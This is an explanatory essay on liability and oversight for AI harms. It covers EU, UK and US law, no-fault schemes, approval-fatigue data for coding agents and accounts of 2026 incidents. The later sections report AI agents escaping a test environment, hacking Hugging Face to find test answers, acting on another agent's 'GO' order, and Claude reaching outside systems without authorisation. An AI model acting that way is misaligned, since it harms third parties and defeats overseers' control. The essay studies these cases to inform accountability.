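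In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI's output had caused her loss, the court could have presumed that the breach led to that output. Besides injury and property damage, the proposal could have covered financial loss or discrimination if national law allowed compensation for it.

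In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The new Product Liability Directive does not cover the baker's kind of loss, and the AI Act gives people in her position no claim for compensation, although opponents of the proposal had argued that these two laws were enough.

The abandoned law might not have helped her either. Its preamble excluded cases where the AI only advised a person who then made the decision, on the ground that the harm could be traced to that person as easily as if no AI had been involved. The lender would have said that its reviewer made the decision. She would then have lost the presumption because of a click that took seconds, even though a reviewer who approves everything makes the harm no easier to trace.

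### England relies on the law it has

In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues concluded in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI. They wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose chair is one of the country's most senior judges, but it does not bind any court. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be.

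They reason that because AI is not a legal person, the people and companies who build, supply and use it have to answer for it. Contracts will usually settle who pays within a supply chain, and negligence will cover most other claims. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

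The statement compares such a system to a child. An adult who carelessly lets a child get matches usually stays liable for the fire, even if the child lit it on purpose. The comparison partly addresses a concern of the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which had warned that courts might treat behaviour a system learned by itself as an outside event that ends the developer's responsibility. Some of that concern remains because there is an exception for unforeseeable acts.

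The final version adds a discussion of hospitals' non-delegable duties. If an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, buys a defective diagnostic tool, it cannot defeat a patient's claim by blaming the developer, but it can ask a court to make the developer contribute to the compensation. Mishcon de Reya explains that a trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool to be used. This would help the patient, who knows which hospital treated her but may never have heard of the developer.

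However, the duty may not remove the need to prove that somebody was careless. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces it to a 2013 Supreme Court case, under which an organisation is liable for its contractor's negligence. If the developer had tested its tool properly and the tool still failed, the trust could argue that there was no negligence for which it could be liable.

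Strict liability would fill this gap if it applied, but Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a radiology machine with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act's definition of a product. Until it changes, a patient harmed by software that everyone built and used with care would probably get no compensation.

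### How English courts might handle missing proof

The statement suggests several ways to establish causation when nobody can see how a system reached its output. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes the simplest, in which experts give the system different inputs and compare the outputs. This works if the same version of the system still exists.

If evidence is missing because the defendant breached a duty, a court can read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the statement's examples: a developer that should have made sure the system recorded certain inputs, and a professional who should have written down why an output seemed reliable. The principle applies only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record, and a developer that deleted its logs on a lawful schedule may not have breached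 any duty.

Courts have occasionally gone further. In *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, several employers had exposed the same workers, and scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer could be liable if its breach of duty had materially increased the risk. The statement suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach.

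In a later asbestos case the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, although Parliament soon restored full compensation for mesothelioma. Under the Lords' approach, each of the 600 patients with missed tumours would receive a third of her loss. The developer would pay the equivalent of 200 full claims, which matches the number of tumours missed because of it. But the money would be split among all 600 patients, so the 200 it had harmed would get too little.

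An English court would probably be reluctant to do this for missed diagnoses. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly dismissed a patient's cancer as harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42 percent to 25 percent. The Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. A developer could also argue that proof is possible, since somebody could rerun the old version.

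The final statement also discusses "material contribution to damage", which applies when several parties each wrongfully contribute to one harm but none would be liable under the but-for test. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The but-for test could probably handle that case, because if neither discharge was enough by itself, the harm would not have happened without both.

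The principle is more useful for someone like the plumber who lost 25 points to each of three mistakes and would still have failed if only one had been corrected. His case fits well with Mandagere's account, which requires several wrongdoers and damage that would not have happened without their combined acts. He would still have to show that all three parties had been careless and owed him a duty, and English courts are cautious about finding such a duty when the only loss is money.

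### Professionals who use AI, or don't

Professionals must use AI with the same care as any other tool. The statement lists ways they can fail to do so, such as choosing a system without checking it, not understanding its limits, or passing on its output without review. A radiologist who approved the tool's answer without looking properly at the scan could therefore be negligent even if the tool was usually right.

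A professional could also be negligent for not using AI. The statement's example is a radiologist who ignores an affordable system that is very good at finding tumours. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected to the draft version of this, arguing that failing to use a new tool is unlikely to be negligent until good research supports it and clinical guidelines recommend it. This seems right, and it means the standard of care will change only as fast as the guidelines do.

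Clyde & Co advises clinicians who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A radiologist who kept similar notes would have better evidence than the lender's reviewer has. But good notes could also defeat the patient's claim by showing that the radiologist had sensible reasons for relying on the tool. In that case, he was not negligent, and the patient would have to claim against the developer instead.

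### Is proof still too hard?

Lavy told the Law Gazette that the causation gap was "more theoretical than real", since courts had found ways to resolve difficult cases such as those about mesothelioma. However, those claims took years of litigation, and the workers who brought them had the support of trade unions and specialist lawyers. Their disease also had essentially one known cause, while few victims of a bad decision can attribute their harm to a single cause.

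In March, Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said it must become easier to prove what caused harm from AI and who should pay, according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). The society welcomed the final statement in July. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had asked for more, including guidance on group claims and specially trained judges. It also pointed out that many developers are abroad, so a claimant may spend money arguing about which country's courts can hear the case.

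English judges could probably adapt the law, as the taskforce says, but only when a lawyer takes the risk of bringing a case. The EU's presumptions have an advantage because a lawyer can read them before deciding whether to accept a client.

### California, Colorado and a federal draft

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded about 800 Canadian dollars to a man whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

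In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", under the text of Assembly Bill 316 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The technology lobby group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

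The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It stops everyone involved from blaming the machine, but it does not make any of them liable. The patient would still have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the developer could still tell the jury that the radiologist should have seen the tumour.

Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that courts will allocate fault according to relative responsibility and that developers are not liable when a deployer uses a system in a way it was not meant for. The act does not create joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect full damages from any one responsible party.

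Suppose a court finds that a hiring tool discriminated against an applicant, sets her loss at 100,000 dollars, and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the employer and 40 percent to the developer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, she may get only 60,000 dollars. Under European Union rules on defective products, by contrast, a victim can claim the full amount from either of two companies liable for the same injury, so the companies bear the risk that one of them cannot pay.

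Colorado also limits indemnity clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. A clause is void if it would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discrimination. Without this rule, a large developer could make every small employer that buys its software pay for the software's bias, and would have less reason to fix it. The bill as introduced allowed insurance and clauses that protect a developer whose customer misused the system. The ban does not cover clauses about other kinds of harm, such as a missed tumour or a mixed-up credit file.

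The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers of the most advanced AI liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer.

### Naming who answers in advance

Another approach is to decide who will be responsible before anything goes wrong. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. The government may authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light, but she must take over if the car gives her a proper warning. The government plans to bring the whole act into force in 2027.

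An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not why. She can be paid while the insurer and the manufacturer, who can much more easily afford experts, argue about the software.

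Both laws depend on which vehicles the government approves. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers complained in February 2026 that ministers had not listed any vehicles under the 2018 act, although cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision were already on the roads. A person hit by one of these cars has to prove fault in the usual way. Rafaela Vasquez would not have had immunity under the 2024 act, because Uber's car was a test vehicle that still needed her to watch the road.

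Under Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. When the firm breaks the rules in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect.

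Regulators have already used the regime to penalise a manager over a software failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank 48.65 million pounds. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, 81,620 pounds for not making sure that a supplier was ready. Abarca could not defend himself as Scott Morrison did over Robodebt, by saying he had relied on what others certified, because checking the supplier was his job.

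At the baker's lender, a similar rule would make one named manager responsible for the lending process, including the 96-second target. It would not compensate the baker, but it would give the manager a personal reason to ask whether anyone could read a file in that time, and it would stop an investigation from ending with the reviewer.

### Fault, strict liability or no fault?

Some countries compensate injured people without asking who was to blame. New Zealand has done so for most accidents since 1974 and now also covers injuries from medical treatment. In exchange, victims give up the right to sue for ordinary compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays for many injuries that a skilled specialist could have avoided, and the patient does not have to show that her own doctor was negligent.

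| Approach | What the victim must prove | Who pays | Incentive to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Carelessness, harm and the link between them | The careless party or its employer | Strong if victims can prove carelessness, weak if they can't |
| Strict product liability | A defect, harm and the link, with some help from presumptions | The manufacturer | Strong for manufacturers, but little direct effect on the organisation using the product |
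| No-fault scheme | Harm, and that it came from a covered event | A fund or insurer | Weak unless contributions rise with the number of injuries |

The effect on incentives depends mostly on how many victims can prove their claims. Suppose a hospital could spend 200,000 euros a year on having a second radiologist read doubtful scans, and this would prevent ten missed tumours that each cause 50,000 euros of harm. The second reading would prevent 500,000 euros of harm, so the hospital should pay for it. But if only one victim in ten can prove negligence, the hospital expects to pay 50,000 euros in compensation and saves money by doing nothing. If six in ten could prove it, the hospital would expect to pay 300,000 euros and would hire the radiologist. A no-fault scheme that charged every hospital the same fee would compensate all ten patients but give this hospital no financial reason to change.

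An ordinary no-fault scheme does not require patients to prove fault, but it still has to establish what caused the harm. It must distinguish a patient who died because her tumour was missed from one whose tumour nobody could have treated. A scheme can also charge higher fees to hospitals with more injuries, but then it has to know which injuries each hospital's practices caused.

The American scheme for vaccine injuries avoids much of this argument by using a table. If a listed injury appears within a set time after a listed vaccine, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. A small tax on each dose pays for the awards. Under a similar table for automated decisions, anyone refused credit because of another person's debt could receive a fixed sum. This would suit common, easily recognised errors, but would be of little use for a badly calculated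 score that the applicant never learns about.

A no-fault scheme also removes the lawsuit that might have revealed internal documents. In New Zealand, a separate commissioner investigates patients' complaints about their care, so a patient can receive compensation from one body and ask another to find out what happened.

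## What changes when the system is an AI agent that takes many actions by itself?

For each file, the reviewer at the baker's lender decides only whether to refuse the loan. Overseeing an AI agent is much more demanding. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out one action after another, without anyone having programmed the individual steps. It may read files, run programs and send messages, and what it finds at one step affects what it tries next.

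Suppose the lender asks an agent to process the day's applications. For the baker, it fetches her credit file, writes a note for the lender's records, changes her status in the database and drafts a refusal. It does the same for other applicants, taking 200 actions in an afternoon. The baker's credit file contains the stray default, and each later action follows sensibly from it. When the "Send letter?" prompt appears, the person approving the letter sees nothing wrong, because the letter matches the note and the note matches the file.

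The person who reviews an agent's actions is usually its user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the user wants the agent to finish the task but is also supposed to supervise it. Rejecting an action delays the user's own work.

### How often do people say no?

The best figures come from coding agents, which write and run software and have traditionally asked permission before many of their actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

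According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users have bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

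Like an override rate, the 97 percent figure does not measure how many dangerous commands people catch. Anthropic tested this by showing 1,053 paid testers a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so also having a person approve every command would have blocked few more.

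These numbers matter more over a long session. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by the lender's agent would do serious harm. Over 200 actions, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. A person who stopped 13.6 percent of harmful actions would lower that chance to about 16 percent, while a check that stopped 89 percent would lower it to about 2 percent.

Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with its own check, which became the default on several plans in August. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Anthropic also did not report how often the check blocked safe commands in this test, so the comparison is incomplete. Even with these limitations, a catch rate that falls to 5 percent is hard to dismiss.

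Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting live data, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

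### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents not only tires people but also weakens the skills that supervision requires. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The argument builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research linking long use of automation to weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. They also cite a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as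 a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

They add that the agent may get worse too. If a company trains it on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage users from looking closely.

There is good evidence for the first steps of this argument, which are that people approve too readily, that they do so more as a session goes on, and that experts take shortcuts. The claim about lasting loss of skill is more of an extrapolation, because the essay experiment did not involve supervision, and the fall in adenoma detection at the Polish endoscopy centres concerned doctors assisted by AI, not people overseeing agents. Showing that supervision itself erodes skill would require following the same supervisors for months and testing them without the agent. The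 training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential".

Several of the proposed remedies resemble those for single decisions, such as recording a view before seeing the agent's recommendation and planting known errors. Others suit long sessions better:

- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes together, so that the person can judge related actions as a whole.
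- At high-stakes moments, the screen asks what assumption the approval rests on.
- The organisation tracks whether reviews get shorter while the agent's work gets more complex.
- Supervisors take compulsory breaks and regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Nobody supervises an agent if they benefit from its output being approved.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to look good on whatever is measured. At the lender, a reviewer who knew that short reviews looked bad could leave each request open for a minute while he did something else.

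They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's users are adapting, but by checking less. The share who approve some commands in advance was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

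Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but says that explanations can mislead and that no screen design keeps reviewers from becoming exhausted. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated tool caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did, which makes the objection stronger than the paper allows. With such a tool, the attention of the people who build and test it matters most.

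The last objection is that better-trained AI will not need supervision. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval depends on the same human judgement that is deteriorating.

### What should a person approve?

An organisation can have a person approve each action, a plan at the start, or only actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

| The person approves | Most useful for catching | What goes unchecked |
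|---|---|---|
| Each action | A single command that is plainly dangerous | The combined effect of steps that look harmless, and whatever a tired reviewer lets through |
| The plan | A wrong goal or a bad approach | Departures from the plan, and facts that turn up later |
| Costly or irreversible actions | Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Small mistakes that add up, and actions in the wrong category |

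Even approving each action, which looks like the strictest form of review, can miss harm that comes from combining actions. For example, the lender's agent could use one permission to read a customer's bank statements and another to email a broker. Both requests are ordinary, and a reviewer who sees them separately may not realize that the agent will email the statements to the broker.

People pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Some of those users may have wanted a different result, so the figure does not show that they spotted dangers. A plan to "check each credit file and send decisions" would look fine to anyone, and would not reveal that the baker's file contained another woman's debt.

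Requiring approval only for serious actions saves the reviewer's attention for them. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent run freely on his own code, often in three or four sessions at once, but checks each review it writes of other teams' work before sending it. However, somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are serious enough to need approval. If the lender classes a database change as reversible, the agent can mark the baker as a defaulter without asking, and other systems may copy the entry before anyone reverses it.

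The lender would do best to approve the plan, have software enforce firm limits on what the agent can reach, and require a person to approve the refusal letter. That person should receive the credit file and bank statements with the letter, since approving the wording alone would repeat the old problem of approving a decision without checking it.

### What tracing an agent requires

If the agent uses the reviewer's login, the log will show 200 actions under his name, most of which he never saw. This is an easy way to create a moral crumple zone. To trace the baker's refusal properly, an investigator would need to know:

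- whose authority the agent used, and what that person had allowed;
- which instructions it received, including any from documents or other agents;
- which tools and other agents took part;
- who answers for the agent, through an identifier that links its actions to a person or company.

Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into what data it may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take, whereas ordinary access controls deal only with the data. They also want the log to record every handoff between agents. If one agent summarised the baker's file and another wrote the letter, the record of that handoff would show whether the default was already in the summary.

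Researchers have proposed ways to identify agents to outsiders. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, recommends combining identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of a system its own identifier, which others could use to look up information about it, such as past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending existing login standards with a digital token that records who delegated a task to which agent, and within what limits.

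Since 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests cryptographically, so a website can verify where they come from. The signature identifies OpenAI but not the customer who set the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents, found that most had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI to outsiders by default.

An identifier also helps only while it stays attached to the agent's actions. An agent that escapes the environment meant to contain it may act without its identifier.

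### The intrusion on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, agents running on some of those models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

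Hugging Face's investigators had a detailed record of the intruder's actions, of which they had counted more than 17,000, but they did not know who was behind them. The agents had also used other people's accounts, so tracing the accounts would have led to the wrong people. OpenAI identified the source on 20 July, the day after an alert in its own systems.

OpenAI gave a longer account in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One episode shows why a log needs to record instructions. An agent hesitated because it recognised that acting against Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A log of actions alone would record what the first agent did next, but not that it had acted on an order from an agent with no authority to give one.

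The same account describes warnings that the company missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this access was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

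OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This still depends on somebody responding, but the company says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

### Who might have to answer for it?

Axios notes that when an agent causes harm, responsibility may be divided among the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. In this case OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task, so the problem of many hands is mostly inside one company, though OpenAI could blame the suppliers of software whose flaws the agents exploited.

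*AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, applies the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement to the incident and predicts that a court would consider the usual questions of duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law. Claimants would then have to show that OpenAI was careless in its testing, monitoring or safeguards.

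A company that tests models for dangerous abilities, with their usual safeguards reduced, can foresee that they may do something dangerous even if it cannot predict how. OpenAI can argue that nobody knew about some of the flaws its agents used, but this foreseeability is a reply to that argument, and the warning in May makes the reply stronger. In California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The SAFE AI Act, if Congress passed it, would cover unintended actions like these.

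Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he asked OpenAI for money. Although his company was the victim, he also had to ask OpenAI for the agents' full action records, which he wanted researchers to study.

In September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The state of California filed its own suit in November, and OpenAI complained that the suit seemed to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over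 the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

### Why the attorneys general wanted the documents kept

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant material for their review and warned that a court could penalise it for failing to do so if the matter led to a lawsuit.

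Preserving evidence is especially urgent with agents. Rerunning the baker's file on the January software reproduces her score, but hundreds of agents that influence one another may never produce the same events again, so the original logs may be the only reliable account. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which at least keeps it available for testing.

In the letter, the attorneys general asked for logs as well as documents about earlier incidents, the discovery of this one, and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, including more human monitoring. In Robodebt and the Post Office scandal, similar documents showed what people had known and when. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Alabama followed with a subpoena on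 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026).

### Where the European inquiries stand

The European Commission is also looking at Anthropic, whose model Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 AI companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and demanded more.

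On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

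The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers them, the Act would apply to a model released to customers but not to a more dangerous one still in testing, even after that model has broken into someone else's computers.
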